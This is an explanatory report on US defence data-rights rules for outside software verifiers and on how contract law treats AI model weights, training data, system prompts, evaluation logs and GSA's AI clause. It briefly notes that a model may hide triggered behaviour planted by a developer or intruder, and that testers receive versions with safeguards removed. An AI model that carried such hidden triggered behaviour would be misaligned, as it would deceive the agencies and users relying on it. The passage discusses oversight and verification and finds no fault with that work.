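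The restricted-rights definition bars the government from letting recipients decompile, disassemble or reverse engineer the software, or use versions that the government itself has taken apart, "for any other purpose". Those closing words could apply to the whole restriction, in which case recipients may decompile the software for oversight but not for unrelated purposes. They could also apply only to the use of the government's versions, in which case recipients may never decompile the software themselves.

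The more permissive reading fits the grammar better, because a comma separates the closing words from everything before them. The clause's history also supports it. The previous DFARS software clause repeated the restriction after each of three permitted purposes, so "any other purpose" naturally meant any purpose except the one just named. But the department's own standalone agreement flatly forbids recipients to decompile, disassemble or reverse engineer restricted software, which is odd if the department meant to let reviewers decompile code.

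The definition binds the government but not the verifier. Clause 252.227-7994 does not ban decompiling, so a verifier working under it has promised only to use the code to perform its contract. The small company can ask for a ban in its direct NDA, but the verifier may refuse it as an additional term. A firm that signs the standalone agreement makes the promise itself, and the small company can sue if the firm breaks it.

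The safest course is for a government laboratory to decompile the program and give the result to the verifier for oversight. The definition implies that the government's right to modify software includes taking it apart, and either reading of the closing words would let the verifier use the result for a permitted purpose.

Neither text defines reverse engineering. Finding which inputs make the navigation module fail is ordinary testing and probably doesn't count, but working out the formula of its noise filter from thousands of inputs and outputs might.

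### Who owns the findings

The verifier normally owns the report it writes, and the government receives a licence. If the verifier's contract specifies the tests and analyses, the government has unlimited rights in the resulting data and can give the findings to the manufacturer, another agency or the public. If the verifier runs an extra experiment not mentioned in the contract, the government's rights in the results could depend on who paid for the experiment. The programme office should therefore list every kind of work it expects in the contract.

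These rights cover results but not the tools that produced them. A verifier that paid to develop its own static analyser could keep it or deliver it with restricted rights. The government might then hold a list of 300 warnings that no other firm can reproduce. If the office may want a second opinion later, it should order the raw logs and the tool's settings, and buy a right to run the tool.

### What a report may reveal and who may publish it

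Unlimited rights in a report do not extend to restricted code quoted in it, because the verifier cannot license code that belongs to the small company. Each extract must keep its restricted-rights legend. The verifier should also get the contracting officer's written approval before quoting code, since the department limits how contractors may include another company's copyrighted material in a deliverable.

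Even a report that omits the code may contain restricted material, because the definition of software includes algorithms and design details. A plain-English account of how the noise filter works, for example, could be restricted. The verifier can safely report that the module gives the wrong position when two satellite signals drop out within a second of each other. Explaining the sequence of calculations that causes the error is riskier, but the engineers who have to fix it need that explanation. The usual solution would be to put the findings in the main report and the explanation in a separate annex with a restrictive legend.

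The harm from a mistaken disclosure could be permanent. Evans, a lawyer at Steptoe, argues in *Proprietary Markings Still of Limited Use to Govt Contractors* that data with unlimited rights probably cannot be a trade secret, because the owner no longer controls who sees them. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that many courts have taken a similar view. If the verifier left the legend off a page of filter code and an official posted the report online, the small company could argue that nobody had authority to publish the code, but its competitors would already have read it.

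The government can publish findings in which it has unlimited rights. The verifier has less freedom to publish, even though it owns the report. Defence contracts commonly require a contractor to get the contracting officer's written approval before releasing information about its work, and clause 7994 separately forbids the verifier to reveal restricted material. For research contracts, the Department of War text has an alternate version of the main data-rights clause, which officials use when they want the contractor to spread the results. In this version, the government gives up its own right to publish the work for sale. A programme office that hires a university to study flight-control faults could use this version and approve publication in advance.

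The data-rights rules give the small company no veto over the report and no right to read it first. A programme office could reasonably give the company ten working days to identify restricted passages and correct factual errors. That would protect the code without letting the company suppress an unwelcome finding.

### Employees who report a danger

If the programme office suppresses a dangerous finding, the verifier's secrecy duties do not stop an engineer from reporting it to an inspector general. The federal bar on confidentiality agreements that restrict such reports began as a spending condition in a fiscal 2015 appropriations act.

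The government-wide contract clause that implemented the bar in 2017 excluded agreements that employees sign at a federal agency's behest. Clause 7994 requires the verifier to bind its employees to secrecy, so their agreements arguably fall within the exclusion. The verifier should write an exception for lawful reports into those agreements and into its NDA with the small company.

The separate protection against reprisals does not depend on an agreement's wording. Under section 4701 of title 10, an employee whom a contractor punishes for a protected report can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general within three years. The department can order the contractor to reinstate the employee with back pay.

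An engineer may also need to show investigators the faulty code. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It might not protect an engineer who discloses a design that is dangerous but legal. The engineer would then be safer describing the fault and telling the inspector general which file to request from the programme office.

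### What the verifier owes after a leak

If an engineer at the verifier puts the navigation module on an unsecured server and a rival of the small company downloads it, paragraph (c) of clause 7994 creates two kinds of liability. The paragraph applies to material with any restrictive legend, including the government purpose legend on the control module.

The verifier must indemnify the government (cover its losses, including legal fees) against any claim arising from the verifier's misuse or unauthorised disclosure of the code. The indemnity has no upper limit and no exception for accidents, and it also covers misuse by anyone to whom the verifier passed the code.

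The small company can also sue the verifier directly, even if the two have never signed a contract. The clause makes the company named in the legend a third-party beneficiary, someone who can enforce a contract between other people. This right is worded more narrowly than the indemnity, covering unauthorised duplication, release and disclosure but not unauthorised use. If the verifier secretly used the navigation code to improve its own product, the small company would have to rely on the clause's additional terms for covered support contractors, which refer to a civil action over any breach. A repair firm has not accepted those terms, so the small company might need to sue it under trade secret law instead. The standalone agreement avoids this problem because it lets the small company sue over any breach.

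The clause purports to let the owner sue anyone to whom the verifier disclosed the code, but a contract cannot normally bind someone who never agreed to it, such as the rival that received the leaked code. To sue the rival, the small company that owns the code would also need to rely on trade secret law, and would probably have to prove that the rival knew or should have known that the code was secret.

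If the verifier cannot pay compensation for a leak, the owner may not be able to recover it from the government. Under the previous DFARS software clause, the owner released the government from liability for disclosures that the licence allowed, and agreed to seek relief only from whoever misused the software. The 2026 clause for small-business research contains a similar term. The small company's compensation could then depend on the assets of an engineering firm it did not choose. A programme office could require the verifier to carry insurance, but this would raise the price of the review and might exclude the smallest firms.

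Copyright works differently. Under section 1498 of title 28, when a contractor infringes a copyright while working for the government with its consent, the owner has to sue the United States. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* explains the parallel rule for patents. If an official told the verifier to run fifty copies of the navigation module, the small company would probably have to bring its copyright claim against the government. The government might then ask the verifier for reimbursement under the indemnity, so the verifier should get such instructions in writing to show that an official authorised the copies.

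### Secrecy duties of officials

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An official who breaks it can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Sending the navigation module to a verifier for oversight should count as authorised because the licence allows it, but emailing it to a competitor would not. The act generally does not cover the verifier's employees. An engineer who stole the code to sell it could face a longer sentence for trade secret theft, which is a separate federal crime.

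The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that owners have no private right to enforce the Trade Secrets Act, so they cannot sue under it for damages. They can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

Such decisions often follow a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for agency records. The act's Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information they obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Source code with a valid restrictive legend should easily qualify.

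The verifier's entire report is harder to withhold, because the agency would have to release any part that no exemption covers. Evans doubts that data in which the government has unlimited rights can count as confidential. A journalist who requested the drone report might therefore receive the test results with the restricted code blacked out. Other exemptions, such as the one for classified information, could still apply.

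### Claims against the United States

If an official releases restricted code without authority, the owner's most direct claim is for breach of contract, usually brought in the Court of Federal Claims. If the Contract Disputes Act applies, the owner must first submit a claim to the contracting officer, and a claim for money must state a definite amount.

The small company has a more basic problem because its contract is with the manufacturer. It may have to persuade the manufacturer to bring the claim for it, even though the two might be negotiating their next deal. Avue Technologies faced a similar obstacle after the Food and Drug Administration bought its software through a reseller. LexBlog reported that Avue accused the agency of misusing its data, in breach of the software licence and the Trade Secrets Act, and that the contracting officer replied that the reseller would have to submit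 the claim. A contract appeals board dismissed Avue's case, but the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit revived it in 2024. According to *CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers* (2024), the court held that Avue's allegation of a contract with the government was serious enough to be heard. Avue still had to prove that the contract existed.

An owner without a contract might claim that the government took its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after expressly promising secrecy. A restrictive legend backed by a licence resembles such a promise, but courts generally expect an owner with a contract to sue for breach of that contract rather than for a taking.

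Claims of this kind have fared poorly in the trade secret cases described here. In *Condec Corp. v. United States*, the court dismissed a manufacturer's suit over the alleged taking or disclosure of its secrets about a vehicle for moving B-52 bombers. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States*, a company argued that state law protected its trade secrets as property. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed all its trade secret claims in 2015 because its lawyer had wilfully violated orders to produce evidence, and did not decide the property argument.

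### What owners have won and lost

The closest case to an outside review involved a Navy boat design. U.S. Marine had helped the shipbuilder VT Halter design a special-operations craft with a composite hull, and VT Halter gave the Navy drawings stamped with a limited-rights legend. In 2004 the Navy funded the University of Maine to improve the boat's ride and handling and gave the university detailed design drawings, according to *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013) on Justia. A federal district court found that the Navy had misappropriated the design and awarded U.S. Marine more than $1 million.

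U.S. Marine then lost the award because it had sued in the wrong court. The Fifth Circuit raised the question of jurisdiction itself and decided that the district court had no power to hear the claim. A commentary from the Federal Bar Association (2012) warned that the ruling could severely undermine contractors' ability to protect trade secrets from the government. In 2013, nine years after the Navy awarded the research grant, the Federal Circuit agreed that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

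Spectrum Sciences and Software recovered money after the Air Force disclosed its proprietary information to competitors. Spectrum had developed a conveyor for assembling munitions under a cooperative research agreement with the Air Force, which put the information into a request for proposals and sent it to outside companies. One of them, D&D Machinery, won the contract, according to a Department of Energy summary. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found repeated breaches and rejected the government's attempt to use a website as evidence that the information was already generally available.

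Spectrum's expert valued the information at about four times the government expert's figure, largely because Spectrum's expert counted the conveyors that the Air Force, at the time of the breach, expected to buy, according to *Court of Federal Claims Details How to Compute Damages for Misappropriation* (2011). In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. United States* (2011), the Court of Federal Claims treated the information as an income-producing asset that Spectrum had lost and awarded $1.2 million.

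Disclosure alone does not guarantee payment. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the government had released a company's proprietary information, but nobody had commercially developed the technology in the following ten years. The trial court awarded no damages because it found the technology neither feasible nor marketable, and the appeals court agreed in 1987. A start-up whose code leaks before it has customers could face the same difficulty.

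In a recent copyright case that did not involve a leak, the Navy had copied software from the German company Bitmanagement beyond what its licence allowed. Bitmanagement asked for $85 million but received $154,400, because the court based the payment on how much the Navy had used the software and not on the number of copies, as Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages* (2025) explains. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

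The other case is a warning for verifiers because the copying came from ordinary development and testing. In 2013 the Defense Department licensed TETRA, a commercial program from 4DD Holdings, to connect military health records. The licence allowed one backup copy. The department's lead contractor made regular backups, cloned virtual computers that contained the program, and created new copies whenever it sent code to the government's test centre. The government had to count the copies itself because 4DD's built-in monitoring posed a security risk on military networks.

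In 2015, 4DD and the government settled what they believed was the excess use, 168 processor cores, for about $1.7 million. The Court of Federal Claims later found that the excess was 290,334 cores. Officials had deleted copies at the test centre during the settlement talks, and the court's opinion in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA* describes how they tried to hide the infringement. The court ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions. 4DD had asked for more than $5 billion, and the court awarded $12.7 million. It valued backup copies at 20 percent of the price of working copies and awarded nothing for temporary copies in a computer's memory.

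In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit partly vacated the award. It held that the trial judge could estimate the price the parties would have negotiated in 2013, but could not lower it to reflect the government's later cancellation of the project, which nobody could have foreseen. It also held that copyright owners cannot recover punitive damages from the government under the copyright statute. 4DD has asked the court to reconsider, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

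HEALTHeSTATE's case is closest to the small company's position, since it was a subcontractor that had claimed restricted rights. In 2010 it told the Army that it had put $500,000 of private money into its software and accidentally failed to assert its restrictions. It later supplied a version of the software as the basis for a veterinary records system. In 2014 the prime contractor, ASM Research, delivered the system's source code with government purpose rights, and the government then hired ASM without competition to maintain it.

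HEALTHeSTATE lost on every claim in *HEALTHeSTATE, LLC v. United States* (Fed. Cir. 2026). It had never asked the contracting officer for a definite sum. Its contract claim relied on a licence agreement hidden inside the software, which no official with authority to accept it had seen. Its copyright claim failed because it had knowingly submitted inaccurate copies of the code with its registration. Law360's *Justices Won't Review DOD, Subcontractor Software Feud* reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the dispute. None of these rulings decided whether ASM had been entitled to deliver the code with broader rights.

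No owner in these cases sued a covered support contractor under clause 7994 or its predecessor. The disputes involved a university, competing manufacturers, an integration contractor and a prime contractor, so they provide little evidence of how often hired reviewers leak code. An owner may never discover that a reviewer misused its software, and one that does can settle privately. The support-contractor exception has also been in the regulations only since 2011, and a dispute can take a decade to reach a final judgment.

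## How contract rules classify model weights and training data

The DFARS definitions do not mention AI models, so officials have to fit weights and training data into categories meant for ordinary programs and engineering data.

Suppose the programme office wants a language model to read the drone's sensor logs and draft instructions for mechanics, and an AI developer offers one. The verifier asks for the weights, the training data and the training code. It also asks for the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request) and the logs of the developer's safety evaluations.

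### Whether weights are software

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of weights, and it needs both to generate text. The program produces each word by turning the text so far into numbers and repeatedly combining them with the weights.

The argument for calling weights software starts from the old technical data clause, which defines a computer program as "instructions, rules, or routines" that can cause a computer to perform a specific operation (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data*, 2023). Weights work much like rules, because changing them changes the model's behaviour even if the accompanying program stays the same. People can't read weights, but they can't read compiled programs either. The definition of software also includes related material that would enable someone to reproduce the software, and nobody could reproduce the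 model without its weights.

Others could argue that weights are a computer database, because they are a collection of data that a computer can process. On this view, the program contains all the instructions, and the weights are only the numbers it works on. Similarly, the drone's navigation program behaves differently when it loads a different terrain map, but nobody would call the map a program. Weights that count as a database are probably also technical data, as long as they are information of a scientific or technical nature.

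That last condition allows a third answer, that weights are neither software nor technical data. Technical data normally describe a product, such as by giving its dimensions or test results. Weights are part of the product itself, and an engineer can learn almost nothing by reading them without running experiments.

Software seems to be the best of the three classifications for model weights. A database cannot include software, so whether the weights are software must be decided first, and the definition of software is very broad. The weights are also less like a map than they appear, because they hold nearly everything that makes the model able to write, while a map only describes the ground. But the text of the rules does not settle the classification, so a careful contracting officer would state it in the contract.

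The table shows what each answer would mean for a verifier if the developer had paid for all the work and the government had a copy of the weights.

| Weights count as | If the model is noncommercial | If the model is commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Restricted rights: the verifier may receive them for programme oversight, but only for use on one computer at a time | Only what the vendor's licence allows |
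| Technical data | Limited rights: a covered government support contractor may receive them, with no one-computer limit | A covered government support contractor may receive them under clause 252.227-7990 |
| Neither | Only what the contract allows | Only what the contract allows |

The one-computer limit would make a large model almost impossible to test. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, engineers have to split the weights across at least eleven chips, so running even one copy would breach the limit unless the contract permits it.

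Restricted rights also limit reverse engineering. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to work out how it reaches its answers, and they often call this reverse engineering. A developer could use the ambiguous wording of the restricted-rights definition to object to such work, even if the verifier was working for the programme office.

Calling the weights technical data would remove both problems, and the government could withhold 10 percent of the contract price if the weights arrived late. But the government could no longer give them to a firm it hired to diagnose and repair the model without the developer's permission. For a commercial model, the technical data label would clearly be better for the verifier, because officials could share the weights with a covered support contractor regardless of the vendor's licence terms.

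If weights are neither computer software nor technical data, the government has no standard licence to use them. The developer also has no prescribed legend to put on the file, and probably could not use clause 252.227-7994 to sue a verifier that leaked the weights.

The Department of War could probably resolve the question by adding weights to its definition of software. It has less freedom to change its definition of technical data, because in 2023 it matched that definition to the one Congress wrote in section 3013 of title 10, according to the Federal Register.

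### Training data, training code, prompts and logs

Training code, the scripts that filter training data, and the written design details of the training run are software under any reading of the contract rules.

Training data are harder to classify. Evans and Conroy's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* treats AI training datasets as a form of database, so they are not software. Whether they are technical data depends on what they contain. Radar recordings would qualify, but a collection of novels, news articles and forum posts probably would not. One could argue that the novels qualify because the developer's engineers use them for a technical purpose, but a similar argument failed in the *Raytheon* case on vendor lists.

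A large training set can therefore fall into several categories at once. The radar recordings would be technical data and the computer code would be software, but the standard licences would not cover the novels. The developer's notes on which sources it chose, and in what proportions, look more like technical data or design details than the sources do. The notes may also be more useful to a verifier who does not have time to read billions of documents.

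Evans and Conroy point out that rights in datasets could let the government develop its own good AI models. They add that a dataset can become more valuable if an online system keeps adding information from its users. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to resist a broad licence, even if its data contains nothing embarrassing. A verifier needs much less than the government would need to train a competing model, and the parties could state this in the contract.

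A system prompt is probably software, because it is a recorded set of instructions that changes what a computer does, even though it is written in ordinary English. A developer's instruction never to approve a flight after a failed sensor test, for example, does the same job as a line of code. A strict reader could argue that a model does not follow a prompt reliably enough for the prompt to "cause" a specific operation, but the prompt would still be a design detail of the product.

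Evaluation logs are mostly test results, so they count as technical data. As with other test data, the government gets unlimited rights in them if its contract required the developer to run the evaluations. The scripts that run an evaluation are software, and the list of questions is a database. A verifier that wants to repeat an evaluation needs all three, so the contract should list them separately.

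### Why the government usually has no copy

Most of these distinctions have little practical effect on a frontier model today. The developer has usually trained it with private money and sells it to the public, so if the model counts as software, it is commercial software, and the government normally holds only the vendor's customary licence.

The government also has no copy of the weights to release, because customers usually send requests over a network to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The programme office buys the use of a service and receives no file that a legend could restrict. The support-contractor exception does not help either, because it covers only material that a verifier receives from the government.

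A verifier with an account on the service can test the model from outside, but it cannot confirm that the model it tested on Monday is the one that answered a mechanic on Friday. The verifier could rebuild the drone's flight software and compare the copies, but it cannot do the same with a hosted model unless the developer agrees to some equivalent check.

Sometimes a developer installs a model on a government network, perhaps because the work is classified. Even then, the developer's licence may forbid anyone to open or copy the model's files. The programme office would have to negotiate the verifier's access with the developer before installation, as it would for any commercial program.

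The problem is smaller for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data private. A verifier can download the weights under the public licence without asking the government, but would still know little about the training data.

The standard licences matter most when a company builds a model specially for the military and does not offer it to the public. The funding test applies to such a model, but the government receives the weights only if the contract requires their delivery.

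### Models fine-tuned with government money

Many government models will fall between a commercial product and a custom one because they have been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. The developer might fine-tune its general model on 200,000 maintenance reports from earlier drones so that it learns the military's terms and procedures.

Suppose the developer spent $300 million of its own money on the general model, and the government pays $2 million directly for the fine-tuning. If the tuned model is noncommercial software, the $2 million could make the funding mixed. The government would then hold government purpose rights in the tuned weights, which would normally become unlimited rights after five years.

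The developer has a strong objection because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the tuned weights contain almost everything of value in the general model. A rival that received them would have a close copy of a $300 million product. The developer could also point out that its general model worked before the contract began, which normally makes a program privately developed. The government could answer that it paid for a version that did not exist before. This is the same dispute over adaptation and development that the Government-Industry Advisory Panel could not resolve for ordinary software.

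Under the DFARS rule about separable parts, the parties could agree that the developer's ordinary licence covers the original weights and that the government gets broader rights in the changes made by the fine-tuning it paid for. Engineers can calculate those changes by subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones.

Some methods keep the original weights and the changes to them separate from the start. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small additional file, often called an adapter. In a common version, the adapter stores the change to each table of weights as two much narrower tables whose product is Δ*W*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two tables of 4,096 by 16 hold 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original. The government could own the adapter, deliver it to a verifier or have it deleted, because it is a separate file. But the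 adapter cannot run without the original model, so broad rights in the adapter alone would let the verifier measure the change but not run the modified model.

The developer might also argue that the tuned model is still commercial because fine-tuning is only a minor modification. If that argument succeeded, the government would have only the vendor's licence to the model and a right to information documenting the changes it paid for. That information might include the training settings, a description of the examples and the test results before and after fine-tuning. A verifier could learn quite a lot from it, even without the weights.

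Supplying data does not give the government the same rights as supplying money. If the military supplies the 200,000 reports but the developer pays for the fine-tuning, the funding test still treats the tuned weights as privately funded. But the government would have unlimited rights in a corrected or relabelled version of the reports, because it supplied the originals. A verifier could therefore see the examples used in fine-tuning, but not necessarily the resulting weights.

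A contractor that fine-tunes another company's model cannot give the government more rights in the original model than the contractor has. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises organisations that plan to fine-tune a model or redistribute the resulting weights to check that the model's licence allows it. It also warns that some datasets have licences that require new works built from them to be shared on the same terms, although how this applies to AI models depends on the facts. A programme office that wants a verifier to receive tuned weights should ask for the original model's licence before paying for the work.

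### What the White House tells agencies to request

White House guidance discourages agencies from asking for weights, at least for checking whether a language model is unbiased. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can be open about any ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The order tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose specific model weights or other sensitive technical data.

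OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 repeats this advice to agencies. Agencies must at least request the vendor's acceptable use policy and its model, system or data cards, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*. These cards are short public summaries of how a developer built and tested a model or dataset. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and evaluation when they need it.

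The advice makes sense for checking neutrality, because an official cannot see a political opinion in a model's weights but can ask the model the same question in many ways. It is less suitable for finding behaviour that the developer or an intruder has hidden, which may appear only after a trigger that no tester thinks to try. The phrase "where practicable" allows an agency with a specific reason to ask for weights, but a cautious official might still treat the advice as a general rule and not ask.

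An earlier memorandum, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers federal purchases of AI more generally. It requires contracts to bar vendors from training public or commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. It also directs agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, for example by asking for the ability to move their data and models elsewhere. Its exemption for national security systems would exclude much military AI, including software that forms part of a weapon.

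### The GSA's drafts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, turned this guidance into a contract clause, 552.239-7001. The clause sorts AI material differently from the DFARS, separating what a vendor brings to a contract from what the vendor makes or the government supplies under it.

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to its main set of standing contracts almost immediately. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped that plan, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The draft covered AI that contractors only used in their own work as well as AI they supplied to the government, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026).

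Under the March draft, the vendor would keep ownership of its AI system and base models, and the government would receive an irrevocable licence to use the system. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that the government would own all "Custom Developments", including changes to a model from training or fine-tuning. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* explains that government ownership would not cover intellectual property the contractor developed before the contract, or anything it developed independently without using the government's confidential information.

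Gibson Dunn warned that it would be hard to separate a contractor's existing property from enhancements made for the government. The difficulty is fundamental for fully fine-tuned weights, because every weight combines the two. Under the March draft, a developer that paid for the fine-tuning with its own money could also have lost ownership of the changes, whereas under the DFARS it would normally keep ownership and grant the government only restricted rights.

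GSA's 17 June revision limited the clause to contracts in which a large language model processes government data, but required contractors to pass its terms down the whole supply chain, including to companies with no part in the prime contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The revision also protected contractors' existing "Background Data" and exempted trade secrets from their documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

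For a reviewer, the trade secret exception could matter more than any of the definitions. A developer usually regards its weights, training methods and data sources as trade secrets. If it can leave these out of the documents it owes the government, those documents will contain little about the model's internals or how it was trained.

### What companies objected to

The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its protection of contractors' ownership, but asked GSA to narrow the data and intellectual property terms further. BSA, a software industry group, also wanted the ownership terms revised. It argued that companies that only provide access to someone else's model would probably be unable to comply, because they do not build or control it.

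At GSA's listening session in July, speakers said that government ownership of outputs derived from a contractor's own data might discourage investment in AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. They also thought "custom development" was broad enough to stop integrators from reusing their own work for other customers. This concern is reasonable, because an integrator or verifier that develops a good method for testing fine-tuned models would want to reuse it on its next contract.

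Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The October clause on data and custom developments

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation in a memo it updated on 28 September. The deviation took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Formal rulemaking will follow.

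GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. It no longer covers a contractor's purely internal use of AI. The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If a vendor's standard terms forbid customers from running automated tests, the clause's testing rights should prevail.

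GSA accepted several of the industry's requests. Background Data now include knowledge bases and other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the contractor developed independently. The definition of Data Outputs excludes both this material and technical information that the system generates about itself. A vendor can therefore treat its performance logs as separate from the government's outputs, and a verifier who needs those logs should ask for them in the order.

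A new category, "Government Usage Context", protects records that exist because the government used the model and that show how the government works or what it is doing. Records can qualify together even if none qualifies alone. For example, a single question about a rotor bearing reveals little, but 5,000 questions from one base might show that half its drones are out of service. An outside verifier who studies real conversations with the model would handle this kind of information and would owe secrecy to both the government and the developer.

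When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and all custom developments, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the deletion clause expressly covers fine-tuned weights and all copies and backups, and requires written documentation of the deletion.

This protects the government's data, because a model can sometimes reproduce data it was fine-tuned on. But it could destroy evidence that a later review would need. If a drone crashed a month after the contract ended and investigators suspected the maintenance instructions, the tuned model that generated them might no longer exist. An agency should decide before closeout whether to order the contractor to keep a sealed copy of the model.

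### Testing and model changes

The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. According to Zava, the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed to its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. Testing the deployed system is an advantage because a demonstration version might have different safeguards or a different system prompt.

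The right covers testing the model from outside, but not reading its weights or training data. It belongs to the government, so an agency that wants an independent firm to run the benchmarks would do well to name the firm in the order, so that the vendor cannot object to its credentials later.

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Because the government can also suspend use of a model at any time, an agency could use the results of a vague test to pressure a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for this than the earlier drafts did.

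The clause gives agencies some protection against unannounced changes by requiring the contractor to give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the model less truthful, more biased or less well guarded. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found. Because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, mechanics could be using the weaker model before anyone tells the programme office.

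When a contractor plans to replace a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. If a verifier needs six weeks to test the drone's maintenance assistant, the order would have to specify a longer period.

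For systems that take a series of actions, the contractor must also supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and the model that handled each request. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A verifier could use the summary to find where a faulty instruction came from, but would need other methods to learn why the model wrote it.

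GSA's clause does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to developers of fully open models, who publish code and data as well as weights. This exception does not cover open-weight models. PSC had called the earlier obligations for open-weight developers unworkable, and a developer that only posts its weights online may have no contract with the company that uses them. The result is awkward for independent review because a verifier can examine an open-weight model much more closely than a hosted one.

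### Defence policy on AI models

Military offices can order from GSA's standing contracts, so the clause may apply to some defence purchases. When the Department of War writes its own contract for a model, the DFARS and the vendor's licence apply instead.

The department's recent policy on AI contracts covers how it may use a model and gives it no new access to the weights. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to add language allowing "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts within 180 days. The department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then fell out over such terms. GSA released its March draft after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

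A right to any lawful use would help a verifier whose safety tests broke the vendor's usage policy, for instance by asking the model for dangerous advice, but it would not oblige the vendor to hand over any files.

In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the department to develop security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights and source code. These requirements would affect how a verifier stores a model, but they do not determine whether the verifier may have one.

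## The access terms that evaluators of frontier models have today

The government usually holds no copy of a frontier model, so it has nothing to give a verifier under a data-rights clause. Outsiders need the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model, and only parts of these agreements are public.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports, and had renegotiated them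 to fit the administration's current policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets CAISI test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, when the version available to ordinary customers might only refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

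NIST's announcement omits key data-rights terms: whether CAISI may hold a model's weights, how long it may keep them, what duties its staff owe the developer, and whether the developer can stop it from publishing. Testing on a classified network might require a copy of the weights there, but a cloud company could run the model on a classified service without giving them to officials. Whatever the agreements contain, the Trade Secrets Act binds CAISI's officials but generally not an outside firm's employees.

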